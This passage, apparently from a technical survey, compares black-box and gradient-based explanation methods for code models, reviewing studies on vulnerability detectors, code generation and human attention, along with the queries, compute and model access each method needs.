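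In the two-call example, which method is faithful depends on the family of interventions. Occlusion gives each call 0, which is faithful for removing either call alone because the score stays at 1. It is unfaithful for removing both, because the zeros add up to 0 but the score drops by 1. The Shapley values of 1/2 add up to the correct drop when both calls are removed, but they are wrong for removing only one, which leaves the score unchanged.

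To satisfy validity, Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B by training it to fill in masked text from the start, so inputs with masked tokens resemble its training data. Hase and colleagues used masking in a similar way when training a classifier, but here it is part of building the language model itself. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The model also has a layer that routes predictions through named concepts, so these results don't isolate how masking affects performance.

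Most explanations of existing models don't meet the definition of validity, and meeting it doesn't guarantee that a detector relies on the relevant code. Training on masked functions teaches a detector how to respond to them, but its response could still depend on length or variable names. The definition does favour some black-box changes over others. Replacing `gets(buf)` with `fgets(buf, 8, stdin)` produces the kind of code that any large training set contains, while deleting the declaration of `buf` produces code that hardly any finished program contains.

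## Tests that compare the methods on code models

Several research groups have compared black-box and white-box explanation methods on the same code model. Nearly all of these tests compare gradients, relevance propagation or attention with LIME, SHAP or token substitution, which also return a score for every part of the input. None of the tests includes program reduction or a search for a counterfactual edit, so they can't show how gradients compare with ddmin on code. The closest evidence is Vafa and colleagues' test on text, where sets of tokens built from gradient scores were four to five times as large as the smallest sufficient sets. Most of the code models tested are also far older and smaller than those programmers use today.

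### Removing the highlighted code

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, tested six methods on four security systems. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP had white-box access. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, a variant of LIME that fits a mixture of linear models, only queried the models. Three of the systems detect malicious Android apps or PDF files. Only the fourth, VulDeePecker, takes source code as input. It is a five-layer recurrent network that labels fragments of C and C++ cut to 50 tokens, with an F1 of 0.819.

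They judged each method by six criteria:

- Accuracy is how far the model's score for its original verdict falls as the highest-scoring features disappear, which makes it a form of fidelity.
- Sparsity is how many features receive a score near zero, since an analyst can inspect only a few.
- Completeness is whether the method returns a usable explanation for every input. (For integrated gradients, the same word means that the scores add up to the change in the output.)
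- Stability is whether repeated runs on one input highlight the same features.
- Efficiency is running time.
- Robustness is whether an attacker can separate the explanation from the verdict.

Integrated gradients and LRP performed best overall when averaged over the four systems, but no method was robust. Warnecke and colleagues recommend these two methods to anyone with white-box access, and LIME to anyone without it.

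The results for VulDeePecker alone support a weaker conclusion. In the table, accuracy is the average score that remains during removal, so lower is better, while higher is better in the other two columns.

| Method | Access | Accuracy | Sparsity | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | black-box | 0.571 | 0.745 | 0.446 |
| Integrated gradients | white-box | 0.574 | 0.839 | 1.000 |
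| LRP | white-box | 0.625 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | black-box | 0.764 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| Plain gradients | white-box | 0.856 | 0.816 | 1.000 |
| SHAP | black-box | 0.869 | 0.813 | 0.440 |

On source code, LIME was as accurate as integrated gradients. Accuracy depended more on the method than on whether it was black-box or white-box, since each family had one method near the top and another near the bottom. The white-box methods were clearly more stable. Two runs of LIME on the same code shared fewer than half of their ten highest-scoring tokens, because each run drew its own random sample of 500 altered inputs. A larger sample would reduce this variation but require more queries.

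Even equally accurate methods could give different explanations for the same program. One code fragment copies 100 characters into a buffer that holds 50. Integrated gradients highlighted `wmemset`, the call that fills the source buffer. LIME highlighted `memmove`, the call that does the copying, and scored `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would probably find LIME's explanation more plausible, but that doesn't show that it better reflects how the model made its prediction.

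The black-box methods also failed to explain some inputs at all. LIME and similar methods need the model to classify some altered inputs differently from the original. In these experiments, about 5% was sometimes enough, but only 31% of the benign Android apps reached that share, because removing features from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious. The same problem is likely when a detector classifies a function as safe, since deleting statements from safe code seldom makes it look vulnerable.

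When a system's weights aren't available, Warnecke and colleagues suggest training a copy on the system's outputs and explaining the copy with LRP. For two of the malware systems, the explanations of the copies shared roughly 70% and 55% of their top ten features with LRP's explanations of the originals. They conclude that this is a good alternative to black-box methods. But they treated LRP's explanations of the originals as correct, and they left VulDeePecker out of the comparison.

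Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, ran a larger test on source code, with ten explainers and seven vulnerability detectors. Three detectors read code as a sequence of tokens: VulDeePecker again, a related network called SySeVR, and TokenLSTM, a recurrent network that reads whole functions. The other four read graphs of the program. The programs came from SARD, a collection of mostly artificial test cases, and from BigVul, which contains real functions with known vulnerabilities. Fidelity here is the average drop in the predicted probability of "vulnerable" when the researchers alter the highest-scoring tokens, so higher is better. On SARD, altering the top token and the top seven tokens gave these results:

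| Method | SySeVR, top 1 | SySeVR, top 7 | TokenLSTM, top 1 | TokenLSTM, top 7 | VulDeePecker, top 1 | VulDeePecker, top 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| SHAP | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Input times gradient | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| LRP | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
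| Random tokens | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

On SARD, LIME was well ahead for SySeVR and about level with the best white-box methods for VulDeePecker and TokenLSTM. On BigVul, LIME led for SySeVR and VulDeePecker and tied with LRP for TokenLSTM, but every method's fidelity was much lower than on SARD. With seven tokens altered, LIME's drop for SySeVR was 0.86 on SARD and 0.22 on BigVul.

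Both research groups tested VulDeePecker, and their results agree reasonably well. On this model, LIME did about as well as the best white-box method and clearly better than SHAP. Any such test favors LIME, because it fits its scores to the model's outputs on altered inputs. SHAP has much the same advantage and still did worse, so the advantage can't explain all of LIME's success. Still, the advantage is reason enough not to treat a lead of a few hundredths as a difference in faithfulness.

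### Finding the flaw

A security analyst wants the explanation to point to the bug, so Cheng and colleagues also compared the highlighted tokens with the flawed lines. They distinguish the lines that trigger a vulnerability from those that a fix changes. For example, one SARD function reserves 50 characters of memory and later copies 99 characters from it, reading past the end. The copy is the triggering line. The fix reserves 100 characters instead and leaves the copy unchanged, so the reservation is among the fixing lines.

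Coverage is the share of the tokens in these lines that appear among the explainer's top choices. For fixing lines in SARD, the top seven tokens gave these results:

| Method | SySeVR | TokenLSTM | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Input times gradient | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| LRP | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
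| Random tokens | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Best possible | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

No method came near the best possible score, and neither black-box nor gradient-based methods were better than the other family. Fidelity did not predict coverage. On SySeVR, DeepLIFT had the lowest fidelity of the five methods but the highest coverage. On BigVul, the best result was SHAP's 0.09 on TokenLSTM, where random tokens scored 0.05 and the best possible score was 0.30. On the other two detectors, most methods did no better than random tokens. The methods were no better at finding triggering lines, where LIME did best on SySeVR, with nearly twice the coverage of random tokens but less than half of the maximum possible.

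The explainers for graph-based detectors varied more. GradCAM, which combines gradients with a network's internal activations, covered about 80% of the triggering lines for one detector. The other four explainers usually did worse than random selection at finding triggering lines. The best method for one detector was often poor for another. A programmer fixed a vulnerability in a function from the download tool curl by changing `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. The detector ReVeal correctly flagged the old version, but none of the five graph explainers highlighted the line that was changed.

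Labelled lines of this kind are scarce, so *Hunting for Truth* (Ganz, Rall and colleagues, 2023) uses crashes found by fuzzing instead. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs to make it crash, and a directed fuzzer steers those inputs towards chosen lines. Ganz and colleagues steered one towards the lines that each explainer had highlighted, then reproduced any crash and recorded which lines had run. If the highlighted lines lead to real crashes, the explanation points to a real flaw. They tested explanations for two graph-based detectors, Devign and ReVeal, and two token-based ones, VulDeeLocator and LineVul.

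Explainers designed for graphs did best. This contradicts Warnecke and colleagues and *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (Ganz, Härterich and colleagues, 2021), which had judged explanations by properties such as accuracy and sparsity that can be measured without knowing where the flaw is. The 2023 paper illustrates the difference with a bug in the XML library libxml2, where a string's length overflows, the program reserves too little memory and `memcpy` writes past the end. GNNExplainer, a graph method, did worst by the 2021 criteria but highlighted code close to the crash. Smoothgrad, a gradient method, highlighted the statement that increments the length and a harmless `return`.

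The example also shows a weakness of judging explanations by crashes. The overflow starts with the length counter, so Smoothgrad had arguably found part of the root cause, while GNNExplainer had found code near the damage. The fuzzer also can't check code it never reaches, and a flaw may not cause a crash during the test. The result doesn't clearly favour either family, because GNNExplainer, which Ganz and colleagues class as black-box, trains a mask over the program graph, and this normally requires gradients from the detector.

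In October 2025, *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* again compared explanations with labelled lines, this time only for transformers. It covers CodeBERT, LineVul and CodeT5-Small, each trained on three datasets in turn and then tested on about 1,000 vulnerable functions from BigVul. The explanations came from attention, a version of LRP for transformers, and integrated gradients, with no black-box method for comparison. Let r_l be the relevance of line l, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let g_l be 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other. The match between them is

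$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

It is 1 when all the relevance falls on the flawed lines. A vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0.

LineVul trained on BigVul detected vulnerable functions with an F1 of 0.91, but its alignment score was only 0.096 when explained with integrated gradients and 0.121 with first-layer attention. Alignment was between about 0.08 and 0.14 for all six detectors trained on BigVul or the Devign dataset (which shares its name with a detector). First-layer attention scored higher than integrated gradients for five of the six. This is little reason to prefer attention, because an explanation can highlight the flaw without reflecting what the detector used.

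These scores may be better than they look. Suppose a function has 20 lines, the flawed line has a relevance of 1 and every other line has 0.3. An analyst who read the lines in order of relevance would see the flaw first, but the alignment would be 1/6.7, or about 0.15. A low score can therefore come from small relevance values on many harmless lines, and the paper gives no score for random relevance for comparison. The results for detectors trained on the third dataset, PrimeVul, are harder to explain. CodeBERT's alignment with first-layer attention was 0.00004. Missed functions lower the average, but an F1 of 0.17 is possible only if the detector found at least 9% of the vulnerable functions, so misses alone can't explain a score that low.

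### When the detector is at fault

An explanation that misses the flaw may misrepresent how the detector made its prediction. Alternatively, the detector may have made the correct prediction by relying on something other than the flaw, in which case a faithful explanation will point to the wrong line. Coverage and alignment can't distinguish these cases, but other experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that their detectors cause many of these misses.

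The researchers took vulnerable functions from SARD that the detectors had flagged correctly and repaired them by hand in ways absent from the training data. For the function that copies 99 characters from a 50-character source, they shortened the copy or shrank the destination instead of enlarging the source. All seven detectors still labelled most of the repaired functions vulnerable, with accuracy between 10% and 32%, 55 to 87 percentage points lower than on the dataset's own fixes. The detectors had apparently learned to recognise SARD's usual repair rather than to check whether the overflow was still there.

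DeepWuKong, one of the graph-based detectors, was sensitive to an even less relevant feature, the numbering of variables. Its preprocessing replaces variable names with numbered ones such as VAR1 and VAR2. When the researchers changed the numbering in one pair of functions, the detector misclassified both the vulnerable version and the fixed one. A faithful explanation of those predictions would highlight the variable numbers and cover little of the flaw.

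The best evidence comes from a retraining experiment. Cheng and colleagues trained three detectors again on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions with the same number of lines, so that little besides the fixing lines could separate the two classes. They then explained the old and new detectors with the same methods. For TokenLSTM, coverage of the fixing lines by the top seven tokens changed as follows:

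| Method | Original training | Training on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| LRP | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Input times gradient | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| LIME | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Four of the five explainers found more of the fixing lines although the explainers themselves had not changed, so part of the original shortfall must have come from the detector. The explainers may also have contributed to the shortfall, since results for the two graph-based detectors were more mixed and even the best figure for TokenLSTM is far from perfect.

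Fidelity fell for all five methods on the retrained TokenLSTM, although coverage rose for most of them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors, and that explainers that work by altering the input are unsuitable for these detectors. They support this with another test, in which they made small random changes to each program. Across the seven detectors, 43% to 90% of the changes that flipped the verdict touched neither a triggering line nor a fixing line.

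Their conclusion holds for an analyst who wants to find the bug, but not for a developer who wants to know what the detector relied on, because an explanation that highlights a token unrelated to the bug is still correct if changing that token flips the verdict. The flip rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the flawed lines make up a tenth of a program, about 90% of random single-token changes will miss them, and so will about 90% of the flips if the detector gives those lines no special weight. The retraining experiment also doesn't count against all black-box methods, since on TokenLSTM, SHAP gained more coverage than any white-box method.

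The labels can be wrong as well. Cheng and colleagues cite error rates of 20% to 71% in real-world vulnerability datasets, and *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* cites earlier work that found only 24% of Devign's vulnerable labels to be accurate. A detector trained on such data may learn to rely on the wrong lines. In one of that paper's examples, CodeBERT trained on Devign correctly flagged a function with an unsafe `strcpy`, but the explanation assigned much more relevance to a later `memcpy`. Among Devign's vulnerable functions, `memcpy` appears in 766 and `strcpy` in only 36. This suggests that the detector had learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerable code, but establishing this would also require counts from safe functions.

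### Matching what programmers mark

Researchers compare explanations of code generation with human judgments because there is no flawed line to find. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, made this comparison on 1,138 Python tasks from two standard benchmarks. Two experienced programmers marked the words they considered essential in each task description, such as "largest" or "sort", and a third checked a sample. On average, they marked 7 of about 30 words.

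The researchers then applied 12 methods to six language models. Six of the methods combined attention weights in different ways, and four were versions of saliency and input times gradient. The two black-box methods were SHAP, with 50 altered prompts per explanation, and a form of substitution. For substitution, the researchers replaced each word with the one that the masked language model BERT predicted as most likely, had the code model write the program again, and measured how much the program's text changed. GPT-4 is closed, so they could apply only the black-box methods to it.

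The table shows how well each method's ten highest-scoring tokens matched the marked words, as an F1 score in per cent. The gradient column is for input times gradient, computed while the model generated the code.

| Model | Substitution | SHAP | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 52.0 | 41.1 | 49.2 |
| CodeParrot-1.5B | 52.3 | 40.9 | 56.7 |
| GPT-J-6B | 51.0 | 41.7 | 47.4 |
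| InCoder-1.3B | 50.8 | 41.8 | 41.6 |
| PolyCoder-2.7B | 51.0 | 42.0 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4 | 46.0 | 42.9 | not possible |

Kou and colleagues report that substitution gave the best agreement and that gradients were generally better than attention, but their results only partly support this ranking. For CodeParrot, input times gradient beat substitution, and attention from the last layer beat both with 60.8%. They also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. On this measure, input times gradient averaged 0.31 over the five open models at ten tokens, ahead of substitution at 0.26 and SHAP at 0.18. They write that substitution led on both measures at this setting, but their own averages contradict this.

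The figures for the black-box methods hardly change from one open model to the next. Substitution varies by at most 1.5 points and SHAP by at most 1.1, while input times gradient varies by 15. Yet the models differ greatly in ability, with CodeGen solving 23.7% of the tasks and CodeParrot 3.6%. Perhaps all five relied on much the same words, but some of the agreement may come from the method rather than the model. Substitution gives predictable words low scores, so it favours "largest" over "a" or "to" whichever model it explains, and programmers mark the same kind of word.

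In a user study, by contrast, students rated SHAP above input times gradient. Kou and colleagues showed 22 students programs that CodeGen had written for eight tasks. They highlighted the ten tokens in each task description that scored highest under SHAP, input times gradient or attention. (The paper names the attention variant inconsistently.) On a seven-point scale, the students gave SHAP 5.13 for matching their own attention, input times gradient 4.59 and attention 3.62. They also rated SHAP 0.59 points higher than input times gradient for explaining why the model had succeeded or failed, and were more interested in seeing SHAP in practice, by 5.04 to 4.56.

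SHAP was thus the students' favourite, although of the three methods in the table for CodeGen it had agreed least with the marked words. Substitution, which had agreed best, wasn't in the user study. The claim that black-box methods did better in both tests therefore relies on a different method in each. The study also had only eight tasks, and its statistical tests treated ratings by the same student as independent. The students' ratings, like those in Vitale and colleagues' survey, measure plausibility. The explanations didn't do much for trust either, as 14 of the 22 students still said they lacked confidence in the model.

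Agreement with people was also a poor predictor of whether the code was correct. The researchers examined 211 incorrect programs and could connect 57 of the errors to the substitution scores. In 25 of those 57, the model gave weight to the right word but generated code that didn't match its meaning. For example, when asked for the nth Bell number (the number of ways to divide a set into groups), CodeGen gave high weight to "bell" but wrote a factorial function. For GPT-4, the scores helped explain only 3 of 39 errors.

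### Matching where programmers look

People may mark different words from those they dwell on while reading. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024) used recordings of eye movements instead. Twenty-seven programmers had read 68 Java methods and written a summary of each. The researchers used SHAP to score the same code for GPT-4, GPT-3.5, a version of GPT-3.5 prompted with two human summaries, StarCoder, Code Llama and a small older network called NeuralCodeSum. SHAP was the only explainer, so the study compares people with models but doesn't compare families of explanation methods.

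SHAP scores and people's gaze were significantly correlated in at most 22% of the Java methods for any one model, where chance alone would produce about 5%. Those correlations were often negative, with averages ranging from −0.33 to 0.01. The version of GPT-3.5 that had seen human summaries did not match people more closely, and a closer match was not associated with better summaries. The models relied more than people did on comments, return values and literals, and less on method calls.

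The paper suggests that either SHAP is a poor measure of what the models use or the models process code differently from people. But long fixations are a sign of mental effort, so a programmer may stare at a confusing call that contributes nothing to the summary. The mismatch is evidence against SHAP only if gaze is a good measure of importance.

The models' SHAP scores agreed with each other far better than with people. Scores from different models were significantly correlated in 85% of the Java methods, with average correlations between 0.55 and 0.76. As with the uniform results for black-box methods in Kou and colleagues' study, the models may rely on similar code, or the method may favour certain tokens in any model. For a model that returns only text, the SHAP library's routine estimates output probabilities with a second language model, and using the same second model for several code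 models would make their scores more alike. Running SHAP on a copy of an open model with random weights, similar to Adebayo and colleagues' test, would show how much of the pattern remains without training.

### No comparison on current models

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to run both black-box and gradient-based methods on the same current code model. Recent studies usually test only one of the two types. Vitale and colleagues compared FeatureSHAP with another black-box method, with random scores and with a language model's guess. Shi and colleagues removed words from building regulations and used no gradients. Khati and colleagues cite evidence from studies of text that rationales are more faithful than gradients and attention, but didn't repeat that comparison on code.

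*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tested three white-box methods, two forms of LRP and plain gradients, on 60 failures by language models, some of them from the coding benchmark EvalPlus. In a test that alters the highest-scoring tokens, both forms of LRP had a fix rate of 100% and plain gradients 96.7%, a difference of only two cases. The LRP scores were also concentrated on fewer tokens.

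A few recent papers compare black-box and gradient-based methods, but they don't establish how the two compare on code models. Shilpika and colleagues evaluated occlusion, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP on six language models with only seven prompts. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* compares attribution methods on general text and finds that some return a compact set of evidence that is enough for the output, while others spread their scores over a broad set. If code models behave similarly, the ranking of the methods would depend on which kind of evidence the test gives higher scores to.

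The older results are weak evidence of what such a test would find, because a recurrent network that labels 50 tokens has little in common with a large language model that reads several files and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Vitale and colleagues ran FeatureSHAP on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, whose weights are public, so researchers could apply integrated gradients or LRP to the same prompts and outputs. If they added requirements to the prompts that change the generated program, they could check whether each family of methods identifies those requirements.

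## What each method costs and what access it needs

Researchers could run only the black-box methods on a closed model, not gradient-based attribution. Computation also limits which methods they can use. For a 200-token prompt, some methods need one pass through the network, while exact Shapley values would need more queries than all the world's computers could run.

### Counting queries

The table shows how many queries or passes one explanation takes for an input with n parts. The last two columns give the counts for a text of 200 tokens, first with each token as a part and then with the text divided into eight groups, such as the separate requirements in a prompt. These counts are based on 50 points for integrated gradients, 500 altered inputs for LIME, and r = 5 replacements for each set of hidden tokens in counterfactual search.

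| Method | Queries or passes | 200 tokens | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 forward pass | 1 | 1 |
| Saliency, input times gradient, LRP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per point | 50 | 50 |
| Occlusion | n + 1 | 201 | 9 |
| LIME | size of the sample | 500 | at most 256 |
| ddmin, best case | 2 log₂ n | 15 | 6 |
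| ddmin, worst case | n² + 3n | 40,600 | 88 |
| Counterfactual search, extending the best candidate to two tokens | r(2n − 1) | 1,995 | 75 |
| Counterfactual search, every set of one or two tokens | rn(n + 1)/2 | 100,500 | 180 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 100(n − 1) + 2 | 19,902 | 702 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 256 |

Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* proves best-case and worst-case limits on the number of queries ddmin needs for an input of n parts. In the best case, a single part is enough to preserve the output, and every input containing that part preserves it. ddmin then works like a binary search, with at most two queries each time it halves the input. In the worst case, no query preserves the output until the chunks are single parts, which takes up to 4n queries. After that, ddmin can remove only the last part it tries in each round, so testing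 all the others first adds another n² − n queries.

With eight groups, computing exact Shapley values takes fewer model calls than estimating them from 100 random orders. Grouping doesn't reduce the computation for gradient methods, because one backward pass scores all the tokens and the explainer only has to add up the scores in each group.

For a model that writes code, integrated gradients needs 50 × 100 = 5,000 forward and backward passes to explain each of 100 generated tokens separately. It needs only 50 to explain the log-probability of the whole program, because that is a single number with a single gradient. Each black-box query usually requires the model to generate a new program one token at a time, which is much slower than a single pass over existing text.

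Waiting time depends on whether queries can be submitted together, as well as on their number. An explainer can choose all the altered inputs for occlusion, LIME or Shapley values in advance and submit them at once, but each round of ddmin queries depends on the results of the previous round. The bill also depends on input length, since commercial services usually charge by the token. Occlusion sends almost the whole input each time, so it processes about 40,000 input tokens for a 200-token function and 4 million for a 2,000-token one. ddmin's queries get shorter as the input shrinks.

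Computing gradients takes more memory than running an ordinary query. A network that only produces an output can discard most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs the activations from every layer. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 two-byte numbers per token in each, storing one set of activations per layer takes about 52 megabytes for 200 tokens and 26 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Real networks keep several such sets per layer. Software can save memory by storing only some of the activations and recomputing the rest during the backward pass, but this requires extra computation.

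### What reduction costs in practice

ddmin rarely comes near its worst case. Zeller used it to shrink a 755-character C program that crashed a compiler. The formula allows more than 570,000 tests for an input of that length, but the run took 733, most of them in a 34-second stretch at the end.

The last few deletions can take the most tests. In another of Zeller's experiments, ddmin needed 494 tests to reduce an input that crashed the program FLEX from a million random characters to 2,122. It then took more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character. Someone who wants to know roughly which part of a function matters can stop much earlier, though the result is then not guaranteed to be 1-minimal.

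Rabin and colleagues used SIVAND to reduce methods averaging 76 tokens for two method-naming models. The worst case at that size is about 6,000 queries, but SIVAND generated only about 350 candidates, of which about 37 were valid programs that the model could process. A reduction still took 106 seconds on average for code2vec and 59 for code2seq, and the slowest took almost 12 minutes. Reductions for the variable-misuse models took about 240 candidates and less than four seconds. Rabin and colleagues attribute the extra time for method naming to parsing, so generating fewer invalid programs would have saved more time than using a faster model.

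Newer versions of delta debugging save queries by skipping those that rarely succeed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, examined 901,128 queries that ddmin made while reducing 20 C programs that had exposed compiler bugs. In 490,896 of them (54%), ddmin kept one small chunk and removed everything else, and only 9 of these queries succeeded. Another 19% repeated deletions that had failed earlier, and only 0.13% of those succeeded.

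ProbDD, a variant from another team, avoids both kinds of query. It estimates how likely each part is to be necessary and tries to delete the least likely parts first. Zhang and colleagues replaced the estimates with a fixed schedule of shrinking chunk sizes, and this simpler version, CDD, performed equally well. On 76 software benchmarks, both used about 52% fewer queries and 27–30% less time than ddmin, and their results were similar in size. Neither guarantees a 1-minimal result. On the C programs, 1.1% of ProbDD's runs left at least one part that could still be removed. Repeating the reduction until nothing changes recovers some of these parts.

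The savings may be smaller for code models. A compiler crash usually depends on several pieces of a program, so a small chunk alone almost never reproduces it. But a code model often needs very little of its input. In the two-call example, ddmin found its answer using only queries that kept one chunk.

A minute or two is acceptable for explaining a single puzzling output, but not for surveying a large collection. In *Diet Code Is Healthy*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) ran SIVAND on 50 Java functions in 104 minutes and on 50 Python functions in 77. At that rate, 10,000 functions would take between 250 and 350 hours, and the team estimated more than 30,000 hours for the million-odd functions in their benchmark. Their own tool, DietCode, shortens 10,000 functions in two minutes because it looks up average attention weights, computed in advance, for each kind of token and statement, and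 never checks whether the model's output stays the same. DietCode is meant to reduce the computation needed to run models, so its speed is little guide to how long it takes to explain a particular output.

### What a natural edit costs

The counterfactual search at Facebook took between 30 seconds for small code changes and 10 minutes for very large ones. Cito and colleagues could accept this because the company ran the search in the background and attached the result to the code review. For interactive use, they suggest training a faster network to imitate the masked language model's replacements.

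*Characterizing Counterfactual Explanation Search Spaces* (Lutnik, 2024), a TU Wien master's thesis supervised by Cito, measured how the choice of edits affects search time on C++ functions with known vulnerabilities. With greedy search, each counterfactual took 9.55 seconds using replacements from a masked language model, 2.1 seconds using deletions and 1.85 seconds using random tokens from the same function. Searches with the masked language model took about five times as long because a second model has to generate the replacements.

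The size of the parts matters even more when a search tries every combination. An exhaustive search over all sets of one or two changes averaged 586 seconds per counterfactual when the parts were tokens and 12 seconds when they were whole lines. Lines give a coarser answer, but a developer could search by line first and then by token within the lines that matter.

### Can gradients guide the search?

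Gradients might reduce the number of queries by identifying which tokens a search should try first. Lutnik tested this idea with a search that computes integrated gradients, deletes the highest-scoring token, queries the model and repeats until the verdict changes. The comparison included greedy search, the exhaustive search and a genetic search, which keeps a pool of edited programs and combines the most promising ones.

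The speed ranking depends on whether failed runs are counted. Among successful runs, greedy search with random replacements was the fastest to find a first counterfactual, at 0.61 seconds. Gradient-guided search came second, at 1.55 or 2.13 seconds depending on its settings, and greedy search with the masked language model took 4.46 seconds. But 90% of the gradient-guided runs found no counterfactual. With failed runs included, gradient-guided search took 97.21 seconds per counterfactual, compared with 6.94 for exhaustive search, 4.46 for greedy search and 2.55 for genetic search.

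Gradient-guided search thus took 14 times as long per counterfactual as exhaustive search, although its runs were much shorter. It found 0.1 counterfactuals per run, which implies an average run of about 10 seconds, while exhaustive search found 286 per run, which implies about half an hour. A developer who needs only one explanation might try gradients first and switch to another search if they fail.

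The failures aren't strong evidence against using gradients, because Lutnik's gradient-guided search could only delete tokens and stopped after one success, while the other searches could also replace tokens. But deletion alone can't explain the gap, since greedy search with deletions took only 2.1 seconds per counterfactual.

Lutnik's description of the algorithm suggests another cause. The search computes the scores for its target verdict, "benign", and then deletes the token with the highest score. But deleting the strongest evidence for "benign" should make the detector more likely to output "vulnerable". If the software works as described, it deleted tokens from the wrong end of the ranking.

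Gradients could help a greedy search choose where to start. In the two-call example, the scores after single edits give no guidance, but integrated gradients ranks the two dangerous calls above everything else. Deleting the statements in that order clears the warning after two queries. A fair test would use the scores for the original verdict and allow the same kinds of edit in every search.

It would also need better detectors. Lutnik's four models missed 43–47% of the vulnerable functions, so the search had to exclude them. For one model, no search found any counterfactuals.

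With access to a model's internals, a search can also remove activations instead of parts of the input. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers using delta debugging. It sets groups of activations to zero and looks for a 1-minimal set that keeps the predicted class. The method uses no gradients but still needs white-box access. It can store the activations of the earlier layers and rerun only the end of the network for each test, but it still took roughly 50 to 170 times as long as Grad-CAM, a common gradient method for images.

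When each activation adds independently to the class score, Khadka and colleagues test each one only once. They state that the result is still 1-minimal, but this can fail if some activations count against the class. Suppose three activations add 2, 2 and −3 to the lead of the predicted class. Removing either of the first two changes the prediction, so the search keeps both. It then removes the third and stops, although either of the other two could now be removed as well. For code, the same shortcut would reduce the number of queries ddmin needs to n, but it would have the same weakness because code models also react to statements that make a verdict less likely.

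### What current models let an explainer see

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't release the weights of their leading models, so outsiders can't compute gradients for them. Developers with the necessary hardware can use every method on open-weight models, such as Qwen, GLM and the smaller ones that OpenAI and Google have released.

Access to probabilities falls into two kinds, which matter for different tasks:

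| What the explainer gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Text only | program reduction; counterfactual search without scores to guide it; occlusion and Shapley values based on how similar two outputs are |
| Probabilities of tokens the model generates | finer scores for a detector's label; counterfactual search guided by those scores |
| Probabilities of text the explainer supplies | scores for a complete program that the model wrote earlier |
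| Weights | all of the above, plus gradients, LRP, attention, probes and patching |

In 2025, OpenAI and Google offered the probabilities of generated tokens for some of their models, while Anthropic's interface returned only text. Availability varies by model and setting, so a developer has to check the documentation for the exact combination. Token probabilities work well for explaining a detector that answers with one word. They are less useful for generated code, because an explanation method needs to measure how likely the original program is after the prompt changes. A changed prompt usually leads to a different program, and the service then reports the probabilities of that program's tokens instead.

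Models that reason before answering add a complication. Let r be one possible chain of reasoning. The probability of a verdict y for the input x is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x) \, P(y \mid x, r)$$

A service that reports token probabilities gives only the probability of the verdict after the one chain of reasoning the model produced. That probability may be close to 1 for "vulnerable" even if half of all possible chains would have ended in "benign". To estimate the probability of a verdict across all chains, the explainer has to run the model many times and count the verdicts. Gradients have a similar limitation because they usually treat the reasoning already generated as fixed.

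A developer who can't access a closed model's internals could explain an open model instead, but the explanation may not apply to the closed one. In Shi and colleagues' tests, explanations often didn't carry over even between versions of the same model.

### What black-box access gains

A commercial coding assistant may add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, retrieve other files and filter the model's answer. Black-box queries to the product capture the combined effect of all these steps. Suppose the hidden instructions tell the model to flag every use of `strcpy`. Once `gets` has been removed from the two-call example, removing `strcpy` as well and querying the product again would reveal the effect. Gradients from the underlying model would miss it unless the explainer also had the hidden instructions. However, black-box queries can't separate the parts of the system, so a filter's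 refusal may be mistaken for the model's answer.

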